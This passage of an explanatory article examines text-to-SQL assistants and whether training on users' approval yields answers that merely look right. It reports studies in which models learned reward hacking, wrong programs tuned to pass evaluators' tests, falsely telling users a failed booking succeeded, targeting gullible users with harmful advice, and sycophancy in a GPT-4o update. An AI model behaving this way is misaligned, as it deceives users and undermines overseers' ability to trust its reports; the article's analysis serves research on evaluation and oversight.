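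The rest of CoeusBI works like a semantic layer. The model fills in a form with fields for the measure, the grouping, the filters and the period, and a compiler turns the form into SQL. The full system answered 86.5% of 171 questions from Baidu's business lines correctly, compared with 59.1% for the best competing system. The scoring was generous, because three database administrators reviewed only the answers that didn't match the gold query, and two votes were enough to count one as correct. CoeusBI also draws on Baidu's own jargon and rules, so the comparison doesn't show how much the views contributed.

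One of those rules concerns daily active users. A model might leave out `DISTINCT` and count a user once for each record. Experts therefore define the count correctly as a column in a view, so that every query that uses the column returns the right number.

In daily use, CoeusBI handles 95.3% of questions from start to finish and sends the rest to experts. That figure includes every question the system could express as a query and run, whether or not the answer was right.

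Most commercial layers need people to write the definitions, which takes time. For a small BIRD database about a student club, three analysts spent about eight hours in total writing views. Language models wrote theirs in two minutes or less. DIN-SQL scored 76% without views, 78% on average with the analysts' views, and 80% with the best model-written ones.

But a student club's database depends on few private rules like the shop's exclusion of refunds, which a model can't work out from column names. Views can also contain the same errors as queries, and those errors spread to the queries that use them. If the shop's view joined `orders` to `shipments`, every query that totaled `amount` from it would return 550.

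### A library of approved queries

A company can also store questions with queries that an expert has checked. When a new question arrives, the software converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for stored questions with similar embeddings. It can then reuse the stored query with new dates, or show the closest pairs to the model as examples. For recurring reports, CoeusBI similarly goes straight to the view that served an earlier question if the new question is close enough to it.

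The evidence for this remedy is modest. *Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.3, a freely available model, on 99 questions about a cancer research database. The model's accuracy rose from about 50% to 60% when the prompt included similar questions with their correct queries. According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev, Databricks, which sells its own assistant, reported a rise from 80% to 100% on 15 questions after adding both definitions and example queries. Because both were added together, their effects can't be separated.

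A vetted query is safe only for the question it answers. "How much did we sell in January?" and "How much did customers order in January?" differ by a few words, but the second is about demand, which includes the refunded order. The right answer is 400 for the first question and 600 for the second. A search for similar wording could easily return the query vetted for the other question.

Examples also reflect the habits of the people who wrote them. Queries written for Spider usually return one row when several tie for first place, whereas most of the queries it took from two older collections return all the tied rows. Xu, Lin and Ma warn that a model may copy whichever convention its examples follow. Someone therefore has to review the library when definitions change, and if users can add pairs by approving answers, an expert may never have checked those pairs.

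### Asking the user

If no stored definition settles the meaning, the assistant can ask the user. In *AmbiSQL*, a model identifies "largest" as ambiguous in "Which city is the largest one?" and offers area or population in a multiple-choice question. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) describes a system that first runs a query for each reading, so that its question can show how the results differ. The shop's owner might then see "300 if you count only people who have ordered, 200 if you count everyone with an account", which is easier to answer than "What do you mean by customer?"

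Asking about everything would soon annoy people, so Liang and colleagues have their software ask only if changing one choice, while keeping the others fixed, changes the answer. Suppose a shop has completed orders worth 100 in total and a pending order whose amount is missing. If the missing amount could be 50, the software should ask whether pending orders count as revenue, because the total could be 100 or 150. If the amount turns out to be zero, the total is 100 either way, so there is no need to ask. In 120 simulated sales tasks, the software asked less than one question per task on average. Asking about every uncertainty took an average of four questions per task, and 79% of those questions made no difference.

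Models tend to stop asking too early. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 171 requests with 3.6 unclear points each on average. A simulated user answered its questions. Without any questions, it got 22.8% of the requests right. They then compared three ways of managing the questions:

| What the model had to do | Questions asked | Unclear points it asked about | Correct | Wrong with a point left unasked |
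|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask whatever it liked | 2.3 | 73.9% | 74.3% | 17.0% |
| plan its questions first | 3.3 | 80.8% | 79.5% | 10.5% |
| ask or deliberately drop each planned question | 4.2 | 87.5% | 81.3% | 8.2% |

When the model only had to make a plan, it often left part of the plan undone. After a few answers, it would become confident and start writing SQL. The third method prevents this by keeping the list of questions outside the conversation and blocking the query until the list is empty.

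In the first row, the model left at least one point unasked in more than half of its correct answers, so those answers relied on a lucky or sensible guess. On a second, similar set of requests, the third method didn't improve accuracy over letting the model ask freely, but the share of wrong answers with an unasked point still fell from 19.1% to 8.4%.

These figures overstate how well a model would do with real users. Li, Gong and colleagues kept only requests that the model could solve once it knew all the answers, and the simulated user always had those answers ready where the task specified them. A real owner may not know whether last year's report counted refunds. The requests were also unclear by design. They come from *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), whose own prompt warns the model in capitals that it will be fired if it doesn't work out what the user wants. A score obtained with that prompt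 is weak evidence of whether a model would ask questions without such a warning.

According to Xu, Lin and Ma, commercial assistants differ in how they handle ambiguous questions. Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects questions it classifies as ambiguous and suggests alternatives. Databricks' Genie asks for clarification if instructed to, and Microsoft's Fabric data agent also relies on instructions that each company writes.

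Showing the user an answer for each reading of an ambiguous request may be better than asking which reading they meant. Xu, Lin and Ma built a system that first decides whether a request is ambiguous and then answers each reading separately. In a simulation where one request in five was ambiguous, it needed 35 fewer replies from the user per 100 requests than a system that asked. The simulated user always recognized the intended reading, which real users may not. The system also shows matching results only once, so if two definitions gave the same result that day, the user would not see that there was a choice. This is risky for a saved report, because the results could differ when it is run again.

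If the owner chooses a definition, the best approach is to keep the original request and add a sentence such as "Count everyone with an account". In tests with four models, this produced correct SQL for 80.7% of requests. Having a model rewrite the whole request lowered that figure by 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points, usually because the new version lost some other detail.

### Refusing to answer

Some questions have no answer in the database. The shop doesn't record where its customers live, so an assistant can't say how many are from Ohio. The model can decline such a question before writing a query, or a verifier can withhold a doubtful answer afterward.

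Saxer and colleagues tested this with 80 questions about the cancer database that a system should decline, ten in each of eight categories. Llama 3.3 recognized 37% of them with instructions alone and almost 80% with examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions. The examples probably made the test easier than real use, because the unanswerable ones came from the same set of 80.

The model almost always recognized when the database had no suitable column. It recognized only half of the questions about values that don't exist, such as genes in "Martian cancer tissues", because the schema lists columns but not every value in them. It did worst, at 30%, when several columns could fit. When asked for "the score for EGFR in lung cancer" (EGFR is a gene), it tended to pick one of the scores and answer.

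That is the same mistake as choosing between gross and net sales without saying so. Saxer and colleagues tested only Llama 3.3, with just ten questions in each category, and newer models may make the mistake less often.

### Correct SQL for the wrong measure

Ganz and Perigaud write that the layer's query is guaranteed to be correct "if it picks the right metric and dimensions", but the model can still pick the wrong ones. If the owner asks how much customers ordered in January and the model chooses `sales`, the compiler will return 400 instead of 600. The query matches the definition of `sales`, so a check against the layer will approve it. In dbt Labs' comparison of models, Claude Opus 4.6 got only about 87% of questions right even when the layer could answer them.

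The compiler also can't guarantee that the definition is right. If whoever wrote `sales` forgot the refund filter, every report will show 650. Comparing two reports won't reveal the error, because both use the same faulty definition. Someone would have to compare them with a figure from outside the layer, such as the accountant's 450.

Definitions also need updating, because columns and company rules change. CoeusBI updates its views in batches once the number of recorded errors passes a threshold, but unnoticed errors don't count toward it.

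A layer settles only the choices that the people who built it thought of. It may define sales exactly and still not specify what to do when Ana and Ben tie for first place. For questions the layer doesn't cover, Ganz and Perigaud recommend letting the model write SQL, which restores flexibility but brings back the silent errors the layer was meant to prevent. The user therefore needs to know whether a number came from the layer or from SQL the model wrote.

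CoeusBI can also mistake a new question for a follow-up. It may then search the previous view, where a column with the right name can have a different meaning. To help users notice such errors, it displays the measures and groupings it used. An owner who sees "sales, January" next to 400 can check that the month is right, but will notice the missing refund only if they know that "sales" excludes refunds.

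## How users' approval of answers is used to improve an assistant

The owner of the three-table shop asks for the total value of all orders, gets 550, finds it believable and clicks the thumbs-up button below the answer. The correct total is 650, but the software has recorded a satisfied user. Marking the answer "correct" or saving the query would create a similar record. Each of these actions is a form of approval, which means any sign that a user accepts an answer.

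An approval can affect later answers in several ways:

| What a company does with approvals | What changes |
|---|---|
| trains the model on approved questions and queries | the model, and so its answers to all kinds of questions |
| trains the model to prefer approved answers to rejected ones | the same |
| stores approved pairs and adds them to later prompts | answers to similar questions |
| compares approval rates between versions of the product | which version everyone gets |

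Suppose the shop's assistant stores the pair. When the owner later asks what Ana's orders are worth, the software finds the stored question and shows its query to the model, which copies the join to `shipments`. The answer is 500 instead of 300. If the owner repeats the original question, the answer will probably be 550 again, and the repetition makes it look reliable. Someone who notices the mistake can delete the stored pair, but removing its influence from a model trained on it is much harder.

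### What current products do with ratings

Several products store approved answers as examples. Oracle's *9.5 Feedback*, a manual page for the assistant Select AI, explains that the assistant stores a query once the user confirms it and later uses it as a hint for similar questions. Only the owner of the assistant's profile is supposed to give feedback, and Oracle warns owners to check that a corrected query suits everyone who uses the profile before they submit it.

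Kyvos' *Verified Questions for Conversational Analytics* (2026) describes a similar feature in a reporting product. A user who likes an answer can store it as a "trusted example" for similar questions. Kyvos instructs the user to check that both the SQL and the result match what they meant, but someone who can't read SQL can check only the result. The software labels the stored example a verified question whether or not the user checked the SQL.

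Other products, by default, apply what they save only to the user it came from. In ThoughtSpot's assistant, Spotter, each answer has a "Remember this" button, which saves how the assistant produced the answer for the next time the same user asks. According to ThoughtSpot's *Add memory from conversations*, only people with special permission can add to the memory that all users share. Lightdash, another reporting product, is testing a feature in which a language model automatically reads a conversation a few hours after it goes quiet and saves any lasting definitions, corrections or preferences. These apply only to the user in that conversation unless a reviewer approves them for everyone.

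Databricks relies on managers to act on ratings of its assistant, Genie. The company's *Use a Genie space to explore business data* states that Genie "does not automatically learn or change its behavior in response to feedback". Managers can see the ratings and weekly totals, and can use a tool that reviews six months of messages and feedback. An employee who posts on the company's forum as Lu_Wang_ENB_DBX writes that managers can use the feedback to refine Genie's instructions and examples, but that this is "not automatic model tuning".

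Approval has one automatic effect in Genie. If users approve answers that join tables, the software may suggest a rule for that join to the managers. After the owner approved the answer of 550, it might suggest joining `orders` to `shipments` on `order_id`. A manager would have good reason to accept, because those are the right columns for joining those tables, but the question didn't need the join.

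Snowflake's assistant, Cortex Analyst, also accepts a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst REST API* says that ratings appear on a monitoring page and mentions no other use. How often people run a query has more influence than ratings do. According to Snowflake's *Suggestions for semantic models and views*, the software suggests adding frequently run queries to a library of verified queries. Someone has to accept each suggestion, but a faulty query that many people run every week is still a stronger candidate than a correct one that someone ran once.

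A verified query can affect answers to other questions. Snowflake's *Optimize an existing semantic view or model with verified queries* describes how the software can take the definition of "active" from one verified query and suggest it as a general filter. Verified queries also serve as the standard in tests. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst evaluations* explains that the software compares the assistant's new results with those of the verified queries and tracks questions that the assistant used to get right and now gets wrong. If someone had verified a sales query that wrongly includes refunds, an assistant that learned to exclude them would appear to have got worse.

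It is less clear what vendors themselves do with ratings. In *Cortex Analyst*, Snowflake promises not to use customers' data to train models that it offers to all its customers, but doesn't specify whether a rating counts as customer data. According to Google Cloud, users of its reporting product Looker can send Google ratings of individual answers. In *What to do after coaching Spotter*, ThoughtSpot advises companies to track upvotes and downvotes as a measure of "perceived accuracy", a fitting term because users can upvote a wrong answer. In these documents, Oracle, Kyvos, Databricks and Snowflake don't say whether they compare approval rates before choosing which version of an assistant to release.

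### A loop that researchers published in full

For a complete account of how approval can train a model, the clearest source is an older experiment. Iyer, Konstas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Neural Semantic Parser from User Feedback*, built an assistant for a database of academic papers. Their model was a small neural network with no previous knowledge of SQL. They had no real questions to train it on, so they filled in templates with names from the database to make 640 question-and-query pairs, then reworded the questions to get 1,746. After that, they repeated these steps:

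1. Users ask questions, look at the results and mark them.
2. If a user marks a result correct, the question and the model's query join the training set as they stand. If the user marks it wrong, a paid annotator writes the correct query, and that joins the training set instead.
3. The researchers retrain the model and give it to new users.

In each of the three rounds, ten new users, all computer science graduate students, asked at least ten questions apiece. The annotator was a freelancer who had passed a short SQL test and could run queries on the database.

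Iyer and colleagues realized that some wrong results would be hard for users to spot. Someone who asks for the papers at the 2016 meeting of ACL, a conference, might get the papers from every ACL meeting, and the list would look much like the correct one. The interface therefore labeled the names it had recognized in the question, for example marking "Michael I. Jordan" as an author, and showed a different question that led to the same query. If that second question mentioned ACL but no year, the user could notice that the query ignored the year.

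The second aid worked only if the training set already contained a matching query, and that set included question-query pairs that earlier users had approved. If an earlier user had approved a faulty query, the aid could show that user's question to the next user. The earlier question would resemble the new one, so the faulty query would seem correct.

Users chose from five options:

| Option | When to choose it | What happened next |
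|---|---|---|
| Correct | the user is satisfied with the result | the pair joined the training set |
| Incomplete Result | the query is right, but the database lacks some of the data | the pair joined the training set |
| Wrong Types | the software misread a name, such as taking an author for a conference | the annotator wrote a query |
| Wrong Result | the result is recognizably wrong | the annotator wrote a query |
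| Can't Tell | the user is unsure | apparently, the annotator wrote a query |

A "Can't Tell" option is useful because, with only a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, a user who can't judge an answer has to guess or leave it unrated. Genie's "Request review" button is a close substitute, since it sends the answer to someone who may know more.

Users marked 25% of results as correct or incomplete in the first round, 53.7% in the second and 63.5% in the third. Iyer and colleagues call these percentages accuracy, but they are approval rates.

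Much of the improvement must have come from the expert annotator, who wrote about six in ten of the new training queries because users rejected 75% of the results in the first round and 46% in the second. Approvals mainly saved the annotator work. In a simulation with questions about US geography and feedback that was always accurate, retraining after every 50 questions left 54% of the questions for the annotator, compared with 70% when retraining after every 150.

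### How reliable the marks were

Iyer and colleagues checked users' marks from the last round and found that users had rejected 6.1% of the correct queries and accepted 6.3% of the incorrect ones. A mistaken rejection only wastes the annotator's time, but a mistaken approval puts a faulty pair in the training set without the annotator ever seeing it.

Most of the mistaken rejections involved totals that were too low because papers were missing from the database. Users chose "Wrong Result" when they should have chosen "Incomplete Result". They evidently had some idea of what the totals should be, which helps a lot in checking an answer.

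At these error rates, about 65% of the model's queries were correct, close to the 63.5% that users approved, and only about 3% of the approved pairs were wrong. This result is encouraging but fragile, because the round had only ten users and the 6.3% of incorrect queries that they approved is probably just a few queries. The 6.3% also seems to count queries that failed to run among the incorrect ones. These made up 22.3% of all queries, and hardly anyone would approve them. If nobody did, users approved about one in six of the incorrect queries that did run.

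### When users can't tell

The owner who approved the 550 had no idea what the total should be. A hypothetical case shows what happens to the approved answers when most users are in that position. An assistant gives 100 answers, of which 73 are right, as in Google's test of verifiers. Suppose that 7 are visibly wrong, because the user gets an error message, and 20 are silently wrong. The approval rates are also invented:

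| | Answers | Approval rate | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 | 90% | 65.7 |
| Visibly wrong | 7 | 5% | 0.35 |
| Silently wrong | 20 | 85% | 17 |
| Total | 100 | | 83.05 |

About 21% of the approved answers are wrong (17.35 of 83.05), compared with 27% of all answers. But silent errors make up 98% of the errors among approved answers (17 of 17.35), compared with 74% among all answers (20 of 27).

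Software could have done almost as well without user feedback by discarding the seven failed queries. That leaves 93 answers, of which 20 (21.5%) are wrong. The users' clicks lower this share by about half a percentage point.

Approval changes the ratio of silently wrong to right answers only as far as users treat the two differently:

ratio after approval = ratio before × (approval rate of silent errors / approval rate of right answers)

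Here that is 20/73 × 0.85/0.90, so the ratio falls from 0.27 to 0.26. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the share of errors among approved answers stays the same if the approval rates do.

The result improves a lot if users can detect errors. This table changes only the approval rate for silent errors:

| Silent errors that users approve | Approved answers that are wrong | Silent share of those errors |
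|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% | 98% |
| 85% | 21% | 98% |
| 50% | 14% | 97% |
| 18% | 6% | 91% |
| 5% | 2% | 74% |

The 18% row roughly matches the one-in-six rate that Iyer and colleagues' users may have had. The top rows are plausible for people who can't check, like those in Law, Li and colleagues' study who didn't see the code.

The same invented rates show what could go wrong if a company released whichever version of its assistant got more approval:

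| Version | Right | Visibly wrong | Silently wrong | Declined | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| current | 73 | 7 | 20 | 0 | 83% |
| corrects five silent errors | 78 | 7 | 15 | 0 | 83% |
| replaces error messages with believable wrong answers | 73 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 89% |
| declines instead of making silent errors | 73 | 7 | 0 | 20 | 67% |

The last row assumes that users approve of a declined question as rarely as they approve of an error message. The company would choose the third version, which is the worst, and rank the fourth last even though it never misleads anyone. A company could avoid this by scoring each version on questions with known answers, provided those answers are right.

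### Corrections from an expert

A correction can give the assistant new information about the business, which a thumbs-up does not. For example, if the owner types "leave out refunded orders", the assistant has a rule it can use again.

*Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL* (Cook, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such corrections help with later questions. GPT-4o wrote a query for a BIRD question, and an expert explained in words what was wrong with it. This was repeated until the query was right or the conversation reached a limit. The software then stored the final query and a summary of what the expert had explained.

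Cook and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase then tested the system on new questions about the same databases, without the expert. Its accuracy was 51.3%, up from 32.4% before any corrections. Most of the gain came from having correct examples. When the system stored only the questions and final queries, it reached 49.4%, so the lessons added about two points.

Stored examples didn't guarantee that the system would answer correctly, even on questions it had already seen. It scored 91% on the practice questions with the expert's help, and 82% when it later answered them without that help.

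The "expert" in this experiment was another copy of GPT-4o that had the gold query and BIRD's hints. It approved a query only if the result matched the gold query's. A real expert would sometimes be mistaken or in a hurry, and Cook and colleagues note that the method needs more research with unreliable feedback. Their findings therefore show what GPT-4o could learn from near-perfect feedback, and have little bearing on approval from people who can't check the answers.

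### Comparing results instead of asking users

Researchers who train a model on a benchmark don't need a user's opinion, because the training questions come with gold queries.

In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten freely available models this way. After ordinary training on BIRD, each model wrote several answers to every training question. The software labeled an answer correct if its query returned the same result as the gold query. It picked one correct answer, c⁺, and one incorrect answer, c⁻, for each question that had both.

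A method called direct preference optimization (DPO) used these pairs to adjust the model. It minimizes

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(c⁺) / p₀(c⁺) ) − log( p(c⁻) / p₀(c⁻) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model gives an answer, and p₀ is the same probability before this stage of training. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls when the correct answer becomes more likely, and the incorrect one less likely, than before this stage.

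A company could use the same formula with approved answers as c⁺ and rejected ones as c⁻. The formula works the same way whether or not these labels are correct, so if the owner had approved the 550 and rejected another answer, training would make the faulty join more likely.

In the experiment, DPO alone made six of the ten models slightly worse, but it improved all ten when the training answers included reasoning steps written by GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 57.4% to 61.9% on BIRD. The training corrected 18 of its 56 faulty joins and 12 of its 30 errors with NULLs or `DISTINCT`, not counting any new errors. Users often miss such mistakes, but this training did not depend on users noticing them.

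Without the reasoning steps, the same model's accuracy rose and then fell, while the score it was trained to increase kept rising. Researchers call this reward hacking. The damage was easy to detect here because the share of queries that failed to run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%, but it is harder to detect when a model learns to convince the people evaluating it that its wrong answers are right.

Comparing results can also produce wrong labels. Liu, Li and colleagues point out that BIRD's databases are so large that some correct queries time out and count as wrong. A wrong query can also return the right result by chance, and the gold query itself can be faulty. If an annotator forgot `DISTINCT`, for example, training favors queries that leave it out.

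Even so, this signal is probably much more reliable than approval from users who can't check the answers. If about a third of wrong queries match by luck, as Zhu and Choi estimate, 9 of the 27 wrong answers in the hypothetical case would pass. If the gold queries are right and all 73 right answers pass, about 11% of the accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 21% of the answers users approve. All of these errors would be silent, since a query that fails to run can't match. But each would have returned the right result on the training data, whereas the 550 was wrong when the owner approved it.

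A company has no gold queries for the questions its users type, but it can pay an annotator to write a few. Iyer and colleagues did this for the answers that users rejected. If they had also sent the annotator a random sample of the approved answers, the annotator could have caught some of the errors that users missed.

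## Whether training on approval produces answers that only look right

Suppose the owner asks for the total value of all orders on three different days and gets three answers: 650, which is correct; 550, from the faulty inner join; and 850, from the faulty left join. The owner vaguely expects a total of around 600, so they give 650 and 550 a thumbs-up and 850 a thumbs-down. If the company behind the assistant trains the model on these ratings, the left join becomes less likely, but nothing in the ratings favors 650 over 550.

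### A weak claim and a strong one

The hypothesis is that training a model for raters' approval raises approval faster than correctness when the raters miss some errors. In the weak version, training merely fails to remove the errors that raters miss, such as the 550. In the strong version, training makes the model's wrong answers more convincing, so raters approve mistakes they would have caught before.

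The strong form doesn't require intent to deceive. If training steers the model away from the left join and it sometimes writes the inner join instead, the errors in those cases are harder for the owner to notice.

Let c be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that users approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve (the false approval rate). Then

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

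Approval can rise because the model is right more often or because users approve more of its mistakes. With the invented rates from the earlier calculation, correcting a silent error raises the chance of approval by 5 percentage points, while turning an error message into a silent error raises it by 80.

However, a rise in f doesn't prove the strong form. In that same calculation, users approved 64% of all wrong answers. If the model stopped making visible errors and nothing else changed, users would approve 85% of the remaining wrong answers, even though the assistant had improved. A fair test has to compare the model's answers only on questions it got wrong both before and after training.

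### An experiment with programmers and readers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, though with Python programs and reading questions instead of SQL. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method in which developers collect people's ratings, build an automatic score to approximate those ratings, and train the model to get a high score. The experiment tracked whether each answer was correct, whether people approved it, and what automatic score, or training reward, it received.

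For the programming task, Wen and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder and the APPS collection of problems. Each problem comes with 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. In a pilot study, people judging such programs wrote 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this in training, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

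For the reading task, a version of Llama 2 of the same size answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two training rewards here, one based on people's verdicts on such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models.

Ten students with Python experience then judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Another 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. The judges didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

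| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Reading, reward based on verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |

Correctness barely improved on any task. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times, so it directly supports the strong form. On one reading task, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

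In the programming figures, approval and the share of wrong verdicts both rose by about 14 points. Approving more wrong programs raises both, while approving more correct ones lowers the share of wrong verdicts. So if correctness didn't change, practically all the additional approvals went to wrong programs.

Carelessness doesn't explain this. The students spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten did worse on those programs, though with so few students the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

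### How the programs changed

Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests. The model had never seen those tests, so it had apparently learned what kind of test people write.

In one problem, a cinema clerk who starts with no change sells 25-ruble tickets to people paying with notes of 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The original model's program looked up the notes of the previous two customers without checking that those customers existed. The evaluator could tell from that line alone that the program was wrong. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such line and passed all five of the evaluator's tests.

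The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more complicated branching, so the students relied more on tests. In one published example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's passed every test the evaluator wrote. In other examples, the more convincing program was closer to being right.

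Wen and colleagues also trained the models on correctness, which for programs meant passing every APPS test. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than with training on approval. This suggests that the harm came from the gap between the reward and correctness, and that a reward that matched correctness more closely would reduce it.

### What the same pressure might do to SQL

Wen and colleagues didn't test database queries, so applying their results to SQL is an inference. Users of a database assistant make quick checks, much as a student tries a couple of easy inputs. They check whether the result is empty, whether the number is about the right size and whether the heading matches the question. Training for their approval would favor queries that pass those checks.

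The question about women with accounts at the Jesenik branch shows how this could happen. The faulty query returns 0, which a user would probably reject. With only its two values corrected, it returns 23, which the user would probably approve. Training on those ratings would reward the model for fixing the values but not the join.

The change in readability may matter less, because most users of these assistants never look at the SQL, so their ratings wouldn't favor complicated queries over simple ones. But the weak form is especially plausible for SQL, because someone who receives only a number has fewer ways to find a mistake than Wen and colleagues' students, who could run the programs on their own inputs.

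### Problems with the experiment

The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design, because Wen and colleagues trained the model to pass two easy tests and then had it judged by students who also write easy tests. They defend the reward by noting that it agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63). The reward therefore imitates these students reasonably well, but thumbs-up data from a real product would be much noisier, and the model might learn less from it.

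The models are also small and old. Newer ones aren't necessarily safer if they resemble the 8-billion-parameter model in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025). Researchers deliberately added a bonus to that model's reward for any answer containing the word "absolutely". Versions that reasoned before answering exploited the bonus sooner than versions that didn't, though both eventually used the word almost all the time.

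Chandna, Fluri and Carroll make the most serious criticism in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut each reading passage to 482 tokens, although the passages average about 5,000. GPT-4o compared the shortened passages with the originals and judged that about 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could earn a higher reward only by arguing persuasively. In the critics' rerun, it chose the same letter for about 98% of the questions.

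Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes. They supplied the full passages, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they restored the shortened passages and kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline therefore depended on the older model or the prompts as well as on the missing text.

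This undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF leaves correctness unchanged. The stronger claim, that RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing, could still be true even if the model is right more often. The critics didn't settle this, because they didn't have people judge the new answers.

In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with one version of the critique, Wen's team argues that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. The team says it withheld the long document from the reward model because people don't have time to check one in practice. The critics say the original paper never mentions this.

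The set-up resembles a common situation with databases. If nobody has written down that sales exclude refunds, the model can't work out the right answer, and a rater who doesn't know the rule can't reward it. The reading results may therefore be weak evidence about RLHF in general but better evidence about errors of meaning like this one. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that RLHF increased a model's unfounded positive claims more when the model had no information about a feature than when it had information that the feature was absent.

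The programming result, which is closer to SQL, has held up better. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. They didn't repeat that part of the experiment, and nobody else seems to have done so either.

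### When the ratings come from users

Wen and colleagues' experiment imitated paid evaluators. Chandna and colleagues have less doubt that training on ratings from a product's users is dangerous, and say it has already misled users in practice. One of them, Carroll, had studied this kind of training before.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking software returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the assistant negatively when it admitted the problem. After training, the assistant often told users the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

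A database assistant's users are in much the same position, since they see the answer but usually not what happened to the query. But the simulation was harsher than real life because the booking always failed, which made honesty always the less popular choice. Most of a working assistant's answers are both correct and welcome.

Training can teach a model to give harmful answers to only a small share of its users. In another scenario, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users approve of harmful advice, and described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give harmful advice to those users and behaved normally with the rest. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language hardly changed. A database assistant might similarly learn to give sloppier answers to users who never question its work, if it could identify them from the conversation,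 but nobody has tested this.

Real users took part in a much larger trial at Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which answers from the company's chatbot would get a heart emoji, known as a Love Reaction. They then used these predictions as one of three training rewards, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, and released the resulting models to randomly chosen users:

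| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | slightly lower |
| 0.3 | +28% | clearly lower |

Each version of the chatbot received at least a million prompts. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and when training put too much weight on hearts, a model would add endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Approval and measured helpfulness diverged, as the hypothesis predicts, but the helpfulness score came from another model that imitates annotators, so the trial doesn't show whether the answers became less accurate. Users give a heart to only about one message in a thousand, often at the end of a friendly conversation, which has little in common with judging whether a sales figure is correct.

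One finding from this trial does apply to databases. The model that predicted hearts gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people seldom reward a refusal. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of chat models for a live service, reports that users often skipped the thumbs-up button when the assistant asked for clarification and pressed it when they received a concrete answer. As a result, a model trained to predict thumbs-ups favored long answers over questions. An assistant trained this way would be less likely to ask whether "customer" includes Cho, and more likely to pick a definition and return a number.

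### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT is the best-known case from a widely used product. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28.

The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. It also notes that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers. But OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolates the effect of the ratings from the update's other changes, such as a change to how the model used its memory of past conversations.

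Most of OpenAI's automatic tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. It has since called this the wrong decision.

The case shows that real users' approval can reward behavior that a company later regrets. It is weaker evidence about believable mistakes, because the problem was mainly tone and judgment. Flattery is also easier to notice than a faulty join. Within two days of the full release, OpenAI knew from early use and feedback that something was wrong, whereas a sales figure that is 15% too low could stay in a report for years.

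### Why it might not happen

Users may find out later that an answer was wrong, and training on what they do next can then correct the model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, trains its model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with live users, the model's changes to a program were still there later 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

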